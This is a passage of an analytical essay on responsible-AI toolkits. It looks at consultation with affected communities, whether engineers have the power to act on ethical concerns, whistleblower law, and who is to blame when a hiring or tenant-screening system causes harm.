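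Consultation can also supply local knowledge that engineers don't have. Microsoft's article gives the example of a school bus driver, who knows things about being responsible for 30 children that a brilliant car safety designer may not. Zając and colleagues, whom Kallina and colleagues cite, found that most problems with machine learning in clinics came from a poor fit with clinicians' needs and existing routines. Because clinicians are users, this is better evidence for consulting a system's users than for consulting patients.

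Affected people can also notice what is missing from the data. Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* describes a project with Ottobock, a maker of artificial limbs, to collect pictures of amputees doing ordinary activities. Community members say pictures of amputees rarely show them as parents or cooks, a gap that a developer could miss even after months of work on an image generator.

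Some questions also have no technical answer. An engineer can calculate how well old debts predict new ones, but has no special authority on whether a five-year-old debt should still count against a tenant. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, explore citizens' juries as a way for people without expert training to weigh the conflicting values in a system's design.

Critics reply that the company gets this knowledge for free. The jurors give up an evening, and may have to describe a painful experience to strangers, to improve a product that somebody else will sell. This objection is right about unpaid sessions, but it is a reason to pay people, not to leave them out. Paying twelve tenants $30 an hour for a three-hour session would cost $1,080, which a software company can afford. Travel, childcare and interpreters would add to the cost, but without them the company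 may hear only from people with free evenings and good English.

Payment doesn't solve the harder problem that consultation can give a company legitimacy without giving anyone else influence. The company can truthfully advertise that it consulted tenants, even if it rejected everything they asked for. Kallina and colleagues cite Greenwood, a business ethicist, who warns against treating involvement as ethical progress if the people involved have little power over decisions. They also suggest reserving the term "participatory development" for projects that include affected non-users and at-risk communities, partly to make such "ethics washing" harder.

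Citizens' juries in Burnley, a town in northern England, show that consultation can fail to change policy even when everyone means well. One jury made more than 80 recommendations on subjects such as housing, transport and community safety. Kashefi and Keene, in *Citizens' juries in Burnley, UK*, report that the process had great value for those who took part but produced no tangible change in policy or practice. Key agencies had agreed in advance to support the process, but took no action "because they did not have to". The organisers had set up the jury outside the local system of government.

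Consultation can influence a company even when the people consulted have no formal power. A manager who hears a tenant describe a wrongful rejection may order a correction that no rule required, and an employee already arguing for that correction may persuade colleagues more easily with the tenant's account than with another presentation. Refusing to hold sessions until companies agree to share power could also mean that no tenant is heard.

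Burnley is still a good reason not to rely on promises. Before the session, the company could state in writing which decisions are still open, and commit to publishing the jurors' own report, with a reply to each recommendation, by a fixed date. That wouldn't force it to agree with the tenants, but any refusal would be public. If tenants could suffer serious harm, such as losing a home, a reply may not be enough, and they have a stronger claim to veto particular uses of the software.

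### Consulting people before the main decisions

Most tools for affected communities apply after a system is in use. By then the company has chosen the system's purpose, bought the data and signed up customers. The tenants can still ask for a correction or an appeal, but they will find it much harder to argue that landlords shouldn't have the score at all. Even the Seattle questionnaire, which residents can use before the city approves a technology, usually deals with a product that a vendor has already built. Community Jury is valuable despite its weaknesses because a company can hold one while it is still deciding whether to build the system.

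Companies rarely seem to consult affected people early in development. The most common methods in the survey by Kallina and colleagues were testing prototypes (42%) and testing usability (41%), both of which require something already built. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most contact with outsiders came late in development. None had set a system's objectives with its intended users or other people it would affect. The objective nearly always came from their own management or a customer's, and only three interviewees used outsiders' views to check whether it was worth pursuing.

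Kallina and colleagues therefore want the law to require an impact assessment at the very start, in which the company reports how it agreed on the system's objective with affected communities. This could work well for tenant screening, where the affected people are obvious. It would be much harder for a general language model, because its developer may not know that a landlord will use it to compare applicants. Kallina and colleagues list this as an open research question, along with how a supplier with no direct contact with affected people could involve them. The duty could fall on the company that turns the model into a screening product, since it is the first to know that tenants will be affected.

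## Whether the staff addressed by toolkits can act on them

Suppose a session with tenants convinces a data scientist that her company's screening software shouldn't count dismissed eviction cases. She could easily remove them from the data, but the product manager may have promised landlords the current version by Friday, and the sales team may be advertising how many court records the software covers. She would need permission to make the change, and toolkits contain little advice on how to get it.

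### The route that toolkits assume

Wong and colleagues looked for each toolkit's theory of change, its account of how using it would lead to a better product. In many of the 27 toolkits, change starts when an individual becomes aware of a problem or a team discusses one. In some, an individual notices a problem, the team discusses it, and the design then changes.

DrivenData's *An ethics checklist for data scientists* says the Deon checklist is meant to give reminders to developers who "have influence over how data science gets done". DrivenData hopes it will provoke discussion among "good-faith actors who take their ethical responsibilities seriously". IDEO's cards similarly encourage every team member to raise a "Pause flag" if a feature doesn't feel human-centred.

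Wong and colleagues object that data scientists may not have this influence, because other people in the company often make the important decisions. They add that a discussion leads to a change only if the team can agree, and that someone who disagrees with the rest may feel pressure to stay silent.

Despite the phrase about influence, Deon states that data scientists can't decide the ethical course of action alone, and that discussions should be part of a larger commitment by the organisation. This is sensible, but it doesn't help a data scientist whose employer has made no such commitment.

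### Noticing a problem

Practitioners seem to know more about AI ethics than they did a few years ago. Deng and colleagues describe a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. By the second interview, the practitioners thought people were treating the subject as more important.

Someone can care about fairness and still miss a problem or make it worse. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found that practitioners lacked knowledge or training. Some of these practitioners had jobs in responsible AI. In one study, participants tried to prevent sex bias by deleting the column that recorded sex. This seldom works, because other details, such as a career break, can reveal a person's sex. Deleting the column also removes data the team needs to compare results for men and women. In another study, practitioners ran every metric in a fairness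 library without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

Other staff assume their projects have no ethical risks to find. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) studied a company whose governance team coached staff in responsible AI (RAI). Practitioners outside that team still tended to see RAI as extra paperwork. A data scientist who was asked about a project's risks immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project".

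*The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) draws on interviews with 40 developers. They had some authority to intervene but often didn't realise how many ethical decisions they made. This is a good argument for checklists like Deon, because a reminder could help these developers use the authority they have.

Many engineers don't need to be reminded to think about ethics. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had been asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The researchers didn't define ethics, so participants could raise any concern. Seventeen wrote about military uses, 14 about privacy, 13 about advertising and 11 about surveillance, such as software that tracked how well grocery stockers stayed on task. The survey can't show how common such concerns are, because people who had them were more likely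 to respond.

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports a 2024 survey in which over half of 421 developers said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. This suggests that such regret is fairly common, but some of the developers may have seen the problem only after release, too late for a pre-launch checklist to help.

### Raising it with colleagues

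A developer who spots a problem in time may still keep quiet. Madaio and colleagues (2020), whom Wong and colleagues cite, used interviews and workshops to design a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They found that work on fairness depended mostly on individuals who cared about it, and that pressure to release products quickly discouraged these people from speaking up. Some wanted to push harder but worried about their careers.

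The practitioners thought a checklist could help if teams used it at points where they already paused. If every project has to answer a question about fairness, the person who asks it is less likely to look like a troublemaker. So a checklist can help even people who remember the question but don't want to be the only one asking.

The engineers Widder and colleagues studied also found it hard to confront a manager or client, and one described doing so as among the most terrifying moments of his life. Some respondents found it harder to challenge a boss they liked, and one interviewee said that working remotely helped because it made him care less about his manager's opinion.

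Ethics staff have to be careful too, although raising concerns is their job. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics workers at technology companies. Product teams were generally agreeable, but the ethics workers seldom had the authority to require anything. One ethics worker, whom the researchers call Kate, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This may well be a good tactic, but it works best for problems that also make the product worse for its customers.

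### Getting the product changed

Widder and colleagues found that an engineer's chance of success depended on how much of the company's business the concern called into question:

| What the concern is about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A fault in simulations used for crane safety | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| A feature | An app that tracked workers, often on their own phones | The engineer proposed tracking them only on site; his manager shared the privacy concern but said the change was too much work |
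| A whole product | A model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt | No change to the code could resolve the concern |
| The company's business | Payday lending | The engineer felt that "It's not really a concern you can raise" |

Staff may be unable to make even a small technical change. One engineer had to write software that rounded down the coordinates of properties, which could wrongly deny people flood insurance. He suggested adding a third answer, besides yes and no, to show that a property was near a boundary and needed another check. The client said she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. He had already noticed the problem and proposed a solution, so better ethical awareness would not have changed the result.

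Ali and colleagues identified three obstacles inside technology companies. The first was the launch date, because teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model, when a correction would delay its release. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined a project at the design stage and could influence its direction.

Another obstacle was that companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users. An intern had to look for evidence that slowing down a platform would cost the company less money than leaving it alone, and he never saw strong enough evidence. When one ethics worker recommended a fairness library, engineers asked "What's the threshold?" and suggested 80% or 85%. The engineers were used to working towards a target, but he often had no clear number to give them.

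Frequent reorganisations also disrupted the work. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ethics workers relied on personal relationships because they had little formal power, so a reorganisation could undo months of effort.

Ali and colleagues also interviewed a director outside the ethics team. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because the company was well managed and "issues like that rarely surface". However, academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

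An earlier study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), found similar problems in interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations in late 2019. The practitioners most often described employers that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad press. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and some volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. Spending time on the company's stated values could therefore damage an employee's career.

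The most important decision may also come before technical staff get involved. Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) argues that companies often use ethical principles to review a system long after a senior manager has agreed to build it for a particular client. Preventing harm could mean refusing the client, which ethics staff often lack the power to do.

### The risk to the person who objects

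A worker called Dave told Ali and colleagues that he left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. If a problem surfaced near a launch, he expected to have to blow the whistle himself, and he saw no protections for doing so. He also thought ethics workers were often too junior to bear this pressure.

Interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team. She left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

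Money and immigration status also affect who can object, so two people on the same team can differ greatly in how free they are to use the same toolkit. Widder and colleagues interviewed one engineer who no longer needed his salary because he had inherited life insurance money. Another pointed out that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which depend on having an employer, may have to leave the United States if they lose their jobs and don't find new ones quickly.

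*Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) found emotional and moral fatigue among practitioners who repeatedly raised concerns about fairness. It recommends making ethics an explicit part of development, so that the work doesn't depend on a few people's resolve.

These interview studies may not represent the industry. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The studies may underrepresent both people with the worst experiences, who may have been the least free to talk, and people with no complaints, who may have seen little reason to take part.

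### What has changed

Companies have since made some of this work more formal. Deng and colleagues found that teams in earlier studies often looked for unfairness by chance or after a scandal, and that one organisation told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Studies since 2023 describe regular fairness tests, internal audits and oversight boards. For some practitioners, good documentation now counts towards performance targets, which could remove one of the obstacles Ali and colleagues described.

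Deng and colleagues still call the lack of organisational support perhaps the most salient problem in the field. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. That total covers the whole period since 2019, so it can't show whether the problem is shrinking. The evidence also comes mainly from what people say about their employers, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

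Formal processes can fail too. The company studied in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* had a supportive governance team and a well-structured process, yet most practitioners outside that team ignored responsible AI. Giving staff the power to act will do little if they don't believe their own project could cause harm.

### Whose complaints count as evidence

Widder (2024) argues in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* that the way someone knows about a problem affects whether colleagues take it seriously. Between early 2021 and late 2023, he interviewed 75 technologists, including company researchers, developers, open-source contributors and activists.

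His interviewees tended to treat building systems as the real work and ethics as a chore. Several counted ethics questionnaires, which often included model cards, as part of the paperwork needed for a release. One machine learning engineer, the only woman on her team, worked out how to complete this paperwork for one product and then had to do it for every later one.

Some people try to raise the status of ethics work by making it look more like engineering, with measurements and automated tools. Widder finds that this partly works, but he argues that it also strengthens the belief that a complaint needs numbers to support it, which makes it easier to dismiss people who speak from experience. He compares this to Sara Ahmed's research on universities, which recognised harassment complaints only if the evidence took the right form.

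Suppose an engineer on the tenant-screening team once lost a flat because of a dismissed eviction case. She says the software shouldn't count such cases, and her manager asks for the error rate. The court record is accurate, so the software has made no error. She objects to landlords using the record against people, and a test of accuracy can't settle whether they should.

A company still has good reasons to ask for measurements. One person's experience may be unusual, and people who don't trust the speaker can check a measurement. Buolamwini's research on face recognition began with her own experience and became influential after she and her colleagues measured the errors. Widder calls such documentation crucial but objects to making numbers the only acceptable evidence, particularly when women and members of minorities are more likely to have the relevant experience.

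He proposes "humble technical practices", technical methods that make their own limits clear. A model card for the screening software could report its error rates and state that they don't show whether a dismissed case should count. The interviews support his account of how some people's complaints fail, but they can't show how often managers reject a complaint because it lacks a number.

### When staff stopped or changed a product

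Technical staff do sometimes succeed. Widder and colleagues report several cases:

- An engineer at a hospital software company refused to work on a rushed update that he thought could endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update.
- A researcher worried about surveillance persuaded his company to switch from identifying faces in pictures to checking whether two pictures showed the same person. He argued that the team didn't have enough staff for the harder task.
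- A contractor resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled the project.

The hospital engineer was willing to lose his job, and the researcher offered his company an easier project. The contractor thought his resignation had made the consulting firm look unable to manage the work. None of them needed the company to agree with his ethics. Staff who are easy to replace have less leverage. One respondent who turned down a contract said "the company hired someone else".

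A company can also make it easier to refuse work by setting a policy in advance. One respondent's employer let anyone decline to work on software for military use. Such a policy lets employees avoid work they object to, but the company can still give the project to somebody else.

In several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, volunteers investigated possible bias in models that were close to release. Their results led the organisations to set up full-time responsible AI teams. The volunteers were not paid for this work, and they sometimes risked their careers by doing it.

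Larger groups of staff have influenced whole contracts. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the Israeli military used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Employees had protested for months against the company's work for Israel, and Microsoft had fired several of them. The effect of the protests is hard to separate from that of the reporting, which gave Microsoft specific allegations to investigate.

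### Giving staff authority

The ethics workers in the study by Ali and colleagues wanted management to require reviews early in development, pay for work such as relabelling data, and let them insist on changes before a launch. Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how an imaginary AI company could improve. One recommendation was to let people at different levels of an organisation veto a project.

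A limited veto might let the data scientist working on the tenant-screening software hold a release until a named executive answers her objection in writing. The executive could still overrule her, but couldn't just ignore her until the launch date had passed. The responsibility matrices and sign-offs written for managers could record this right. It would do little good if using it hurt her next performance review.

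### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees who can't get a problem fixed internally may want to report it to a regulator, but confidentiality agreements can discourage them. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns and a promise not to retaliate.

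California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

These protections cover only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer at a tenant-screening company wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law could protect her, but only if she had reasonable cause to believe her employer was breaking the law.

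US federal whistleblower protections mostly depend on the subject of the report, such as securities fraud. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to add protections for reports about AI. As introduced, the bill would cover reports of security vulnerabilities and of serious dangers to the public, even if the company had broken no law. It would also bar employers from using contracts to make workers give up these rights.

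A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws. It covers more kinds of worker than California's AI law, including contractors and job applicants. The AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act itself, with protection due to start on August 2, 2026. The European AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. But much of what toolkits ask staff to think about is legal, and an employee who objects to a lawful but unfair use of old debts may have no breach to report.

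### Professional norms and collective action

Wong and colleagues suggest that toolkits could support networks of practitioners across companies, who could share knowledge and change what their profession expects. An engineer would find it easier to refuse a task if most of her peers would refuse it too. However, software engineers generally don't need a licence, so a company can usually replace someone who follows a professional code with someone who doesn't. One interviewee in the study by Widder and colleagues quoted the organisation's code of ethics while trying to get a project stopped. The same person said a director had warned, after an ethics complaint, that a career in the aid sector was "pretty much over".

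Wong and colleagues also recommend that toolkits treat ethics as a problem for collective action. Design Ethically was the only one of the 27 toolkits with resources for workplace organising. Others could add exercises for identifying who has power over a decision, or advice on unions and walkouts. A company is unlikely to put that advice in its own toolkit, and companies helped produce most of the 27.

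Acting together makes it harder for a company to single out one person. An interviewee told Widder and colleagues that management might not be able to do without a large group of employees, whereas the effect of one person's ultimatum depends on that person's leverage. But only one of the 21 interviewees brought up unions, and that person had tried to organise one but found no one to help.

Employees start from a stronger position where the law already gives them a collective voice. Deng and colleagues cite research by Sloane and colleagues in Germany, where practitioners said the tradition of works councils had helped establish ethical frameworks in companies. But collective action won't always favour the people an AI system affects. Tenants don't belong to the software company's union, and the union's members might reasonably care more about their own pay and jobs than about dismissed eviction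 cases.

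## What the technical focus means for responsibility

An engineer who can't stop a release may still be the person who signed the ethics checklist. If the system then harms someone, people may say she was responsible, but they could mean several different things.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose an employer buys a hiring screen, and the screen rejects a qualified woman because it learned from biased decisions. "Who is responsible?" could be a question about any of these:

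- **Causing the harm:** Whose actions or omissions led to the rejection? The answer could include the engineer who trained the model, the managers whose old decisions became its data, and the recruiter who never opened the woman's application.
- **A duty to prevent it:** Who should have taken precautions? People can have this duty even if nothing goes wrong.
- **Blame:** Who deserves criticism for what happened?
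- **Legal liability:** Whom can a court or regulator order to pay, or to change what they do?

The answers can differ. The recruiter helped to cause the rejection but may have had no reason to distrust the screen. A head of human resources who ignored a warning deserves criticism even if the screen happened to reject nobody qualified that month. In the United States and the European Union, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages women even if nobody intended it to.

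Toolkits mostly deal with the duty to prevent harm. A toolkit's makers can ask a data scientist to compare results for men and women, but they can't make her legally liable for the outcome. They may also not say whom she owes this work to. Wong and colleagues found that several toolkits use the language of "responsible innovation" without discussing whom a company is responsible to. A data scientist could reasonably think she answers to her manager, while a rejected applicant thinks the company is responsible to applicants.

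### Control, knowledge and many hands

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for what happened only if they had enough control over it and knew, or were in a position to know, what was likely to follow. Not knowing is a poor excuse if the person chose not to know. For example, a manager who tells her team not to test for sex differences can't later use the excuse that she didn't know about them.

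Control and knowledge come in degrees. A data scientist whose manager can overrule her still decides what goes into her report. She would be to blame for hiding a bad result, but not for a launch she opposed.

These conditions are hard to apply when many people each contributed a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. He rejected the idea that the person at the top should take all the blame, because she may have known nothing about the decision. He also rejected blaming the organisation as a whole, because then no individual has to answer for anything. Thompson preferred to look at what each official contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused her, so the involvement of many others is not by itself an excuse.

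Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem to software in a 1996 article on accountability. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of whom died. The causes included programming errors, missing safety hardware, weak testing and a slow response to early reports, so no one person's mistake explained the deaths. She argued that accountability also suffers when people treat bugs as inevitable or blame the computer, and when companies claim ownership of software while refusing liability for it. Her remedies included clear standards of care and, for some software, liability without proof of carelessness.

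*No One to Blame* (2026) describes the same difficulty in AI. It argues that when several roles, teams or levels of an organisation share responsibility, accountability becomes so diluted that no single actor is answerable for a bad outcome. This may well be what happens, but Thompson's approach gives a reason not to accept it as an excuse. Perhaps nobody is answerable for the whole of the woman's rejection, but one person can be answerable for the data and another for failing to test the screen. The practical difficulty is finding out who knew what, which a rejected applicant has almost no way to do.

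### The critics' argument

Critics of toolkits seldom set out their argument about responsibility in full, but it amounts to something like this:

1. Toolkits shape who people expect to deal with ethical problems in AI.
2. The people whom toolkits mostly address, technical staff, lack the authority to deal with the most serious problems.
3. No other instrument binds the people who have that authority.
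4. Therefore, responsibility falls on the wrong people or on no one.

Wong and colleagues come closest to this argument. They write that toolkits construct a view of "who should be responsible for addressing those problems". They also cite Susan Silbey's research on dangerous industries such as oil extraction, where responsibility for avoiding catastrophe too often rests on the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, typically those with the least power.

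They don't claim that no law binds executives, but the conclusion depends on a claim like that, because an executive with a legal duty has that duty whether or not anyone has written a toolkit for her.

### Do toolkits change who people expect to act?

There is little direct evidence that they do. Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues, who studied a European city organisation introducing its own ethics toolkit, point out that little is known about how such tools affect practitioners.

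Interviews in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) suggest that writing an ethics guide for developers doesn't make them accept responsibility for the issues it raises. Widder and Nafus spoke to 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects. Many had employers who asked them to consider possible harms, but they often didn't see the questions as theirs to answer. One said that nobody "from the top" had told him to worry about responsible AI, so he had no time for it in a normal week.

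The interviews better support a different version, in which companies use ethics tools to hand out paperwork. One team had a contractor fill in its first model card. A user experience researcher thought he might do an ethics assessment better than an engineer because he talked to customers, but it wasn't his role. An engineer working on a body scanner was confused by questions about the wider product and business, and felt answering them would exceed his authority. In these cases somebody had to complete the form, but it was unclear who would act on the answers.

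The sample was small, and all but one participant identified as men. The companies might also have divided the work the same way without a form.

### Do technical staff lack the authority?

The evidence on staff authority suggests that staff often lack control over a product's purpose or the choice of customer, but they have much more control over technical details. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees learned from an executive announcement that his company had cancelled two of his team's large contracts over ethical concerns. He agreed with the decision but would have liked the chance to be involved.

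Others found ways to use the control they had. One team removed parts of its software that made it easy to turn face detection, which finds a face in a picture, into face recognition, which identifies the person. Users could still build face recognition, but it would take more work. Another team's client wanted software to track garment workers. An engineer on the team watched the client's videos of people who worked from six in the morning until nine at night, and worried that the software would report their breaks as idleness. Her team kept giving the project a low priority until the client withdrew.

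Widder and Nafus suggest that developers ask what their technology makes easier or harder, rather than whether they have full control. This also seems a better test of blame. An engineer who leaves in an unnecessary feature that helps people misuse a product is responsible for that choice, but not for everything users do.

### Does anything bind the people with authority?

Organizations and their managers have many obligations that don't come from ethics toolkits, so the premise that little else binds them is the weakest of the critics' premises. Discrimination law applies to employers whether or not their executives have read an ethics guide. Canada's directive on automated decisions binds federal departments, and a collective agreement can bind management.

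The critics could more easily defend a weaker premise, that the instruments that bind leaders have gaps. NIST's framework and the White House accord are voluntary, and a decision can be unfair without being illegal. In such cases, a data scientist with a checklist may be the only person anyone has asked to think about the problem. The critics' argument therefore holds for some decisions in some companies, but it can't support a general conclusion that nobody with authority is responsible.

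### Responsibility lost between suppliers

The gaps in responsibility are often between companies. Engineers usually build AI from modules, parts that other people can use without knowing how they work inside. This saves a lot of time, but Widder and Nafus found that it also let people at each point in the supply chain see addressing harm as someone else's job.

Researchers who made general tools felt the furthest from any harm. One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipes for gun barrels. An engineer in the middle of the chain had built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the software framework, because others had written it, and he thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead whose company sold virtual reality services to defence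 clients was much closer to the users, but programme managers dealt with the customers, and he was glad of the separation.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats the warning that suppliers may look after only the components they control and ignore harm elsewhere. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment. Poor records and a shortage of common standards make it hard to trace a failure or find the company that can correct it.

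Sometimes no single component is faulty. Suppose a hiring screen uses one supplier's software to read CVs and another's to rank them. The reading software occasionally misses dates in an unusual layout, which its maker considers a minor error. The ranking software treats missing dates as gaps in employment and lowers the score, which its maker considers sensible. Both products could pass their own tests and together still reject people because of how they formatted their CVs.

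The employer is in a poor position to discover this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that an organisation using an AI system may not know its risks because suppliers keep what they know confidential, because they do not realise they have created a risk, or because the risk appears only when their products work together. The paper would keep the main responsibility on the user, so an employer could not escape it just by buying the screen. It would also allocate some responsibility to suppliers according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent the harm, which are close to the usual conditions for blame.

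Widder and Nafus describe three ways to improve matters:

- **Work within the modules:** Each company adds what it knows to a model card that travels with the product. This is the easiest change to make, but it leaves out affected people and gives developers a narrower job.
- **Strengthen the links:** Customers routinely ask suppliers about their data and the pay of the people who labelled it, and put obligations in contracts. This depends on customers with enough influence to get answers.
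- **Reject modularity:** Developers build a system with the people who will use it, for one setting. In one project, a team spent 19 months in weekly meetings with community health workers, and another six months in biweekly ones, to create a patient intake form.

The last approach produces much better knowledge of a system's effects, but few employers would spend two years on a hiring screen. None of the three approaches simply adds toolkits for more job roles. Even with excellent guides, the supplier's and the employer's executives could each assume that the other company had tested the combined product.

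### The case for technical tools

Only people who work with the code and data can find and correct some faults. A head of human resources can refuse to accept a gap between men and women, but even with a copy of Fairlearn, she probably can't discover that it comes from the way the model treats career breaks. It makes sense to write tools for developers when only developers can do the job.

A tool for a specific user can also be much more useful than one for everybody. Fairlearn's makers can assume that the user has a table of predictions, so they can explain exactly how to compare the groups in it. The makers of a guide for "organisations" can assume almost nothing about the user, so they often give general advice, such as to consult stakeholders. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues' 2026 review of 161 studies, gives this argument some support,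 because many practitioners in studies since 2023 report using software toolkits.

People in other roles may not need toolkits because they already have other instruments. Lawyers have statutes, purchasing departments have contracts, and directors have duties under company law. A survey of toolkits does not cover most of these instruments.

The number of tools written for a group doesn't measure how much responsibility that group has. Kuehnert and colleagues found 64 validated tools for developers and 15 for leaders, but developers may need many tools because their work has many steps, while an executive could prevent more harm with a single refusal. Similarly, a hospital has far more instruments for its surgeons than for its chief executive, who is still responsible for whether it has enough nurses.

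Technical tools can make it easier to hold a company responsible. Once most vendors compare their results for men and women, a vendor that didn't will find it hard to claim it couldn't have known about a gap. Nissenbaum's standards of care would work this way.

These arguments show that duties aren't necessarily divided unfairly just because most toolkits are for developers, but they don't show that the division is fair. The claim that the law covers everyone else has to be checked for each decision, and sometimes it will be wrong. The technical tools can also mislead managers about how much work remains. Wong and colleagues quote one toolkit's statement that if all its metrics are fair, its report "will evaluate the current model as fair". An executive who reads this might think her own part is done.

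### When a toolkit burdens the people harmed

More toolkits for affected communities may not correct the imbalance, because using them can take a lot of work. To use a guide to auditing a hiring screen, a rejected applicant has to discover that the screen exists, ask for records, find other applicants and perhaps learn some statistics, all without pay and while looking for a job. The employer may then cite the guide as evidence that applicants can protect themselves.

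California's attorney general makes a similar point about a different danger in his suit against OpenAI. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that people who use computers shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

Communities should still have access to toolkits. Reporters in Sweden found unequal treatment in a benefits system that the agency had not corrected, and other groups could learn from how they did it. But these toolkits should serve as a way to challenge a company or an agency, whose duty to prevent the harm stays the same. They will be more useful where the applicant has a right to the records and somebody has a duty to reply.

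Hollanek (2024), in *The Ethico-Politics of Design Toolkits*, takes a position between the critics and the defenders. He argues that most toolkits are built on a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits how much change they can bring about. He then examines alternatives that draw on feminist theory, posthumanism (which questions putting humans at the centre) and critical design (which uses design to question assumptions). Their creators don't want ethics to become "a box-ticking exercise for engineers" and don't separate it from politics.

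Hollanek thinks people can draw on many kinds of toolkits, from large technology companies' guidelines to feminist design cards, without "overselling" what any of them can do. A vendor could use a fairness library to measure its hiring screen and the design cards to ask whether software should rank applicants at all, but it shouldn't advertise either exercise as proof that the screen is fair. This advice is sensible, though it rests on an analysis of the ideas in toolkits, which can't show how often an alternative toolkit leads to a different product.

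### Who is responsible for the hiring screen?

Suppose that a vendor built the hiring screen and a private employer bought it. At least five decisions affected the woman's application:

| Decision | Who usually makes it | What they control | When they would be to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal: find applicants who resemble past hires | The vendor's executives and product manager | Whether to build the screen, and what it predicts | They knew that past hiring was biased and chose the goal anyway |
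| The data: ten years of one company's decisions | The vendor's data scientist, within a budget set by her manager | Which records to use and how to test the result | She found a gap and left it out of her report |
| The threshold: interview only the top 20 | The employer's recruiters and their manager | How many people get through, and whether anyone reads the other applications | They never looked at who was getting through |
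| The purchase | The employer's head of human resources | Whether to buy, and on what terms | She didn't ask for test results, or ignored them |
| The appeal route | The employer's head of human resources and lawyers | Whether a rejected applicant gets a reason and a second look | They knew about wrongful rejections and offered no way to correct them |

Technical staff are the main decision-makers in only one of the five rows, although they can advise on the others. A fairness library would help the data scientist a lot with her row but much less with the threshold, because she doesn't have data on the employer's applicants. If her tests gave a ratio of 0.90 and the employer's shortlist gives 0.60, the employer is the one that can see the problem. Not knowing about the gap is a weak excuse if a short trial would have revealed it, but a much better one if the vendor refused to allow a trial.

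Small changes to the story can change who is to blame. If the data scientist reported the gap and the product manager released the screen anyway, most of the blame for the release moves to the manager. If the data scientist hid the gap, her lack of authority does not excuse her, since nobody forced her to hide it. If the vendor and the employer each assumed that the other had run the test, both could be to blame for not checking. A responsibility matrix could prevent this inside one company, but two companies have to set out the division of responsibility in their contract.

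The appeal route is different because it plays no part in causing the original rejection but determines how long the harm lasts. The employer may owe the woman a second look even if it took every reasonable precaution, because a duty to put something right doesn't depend on being to blame for it.

### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act treats software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk, and divides most of the duties between providers and deployers. A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer here is the employer that uses the software, and an employer that builds its own is both provider and deployer.

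Under the text adopted in 2024, the provider must manage the system's risks, examine its training data for bias, keep technical records, and write instructions. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it, check that it meets the act's requirements before selling it, and monitor it afterwards.

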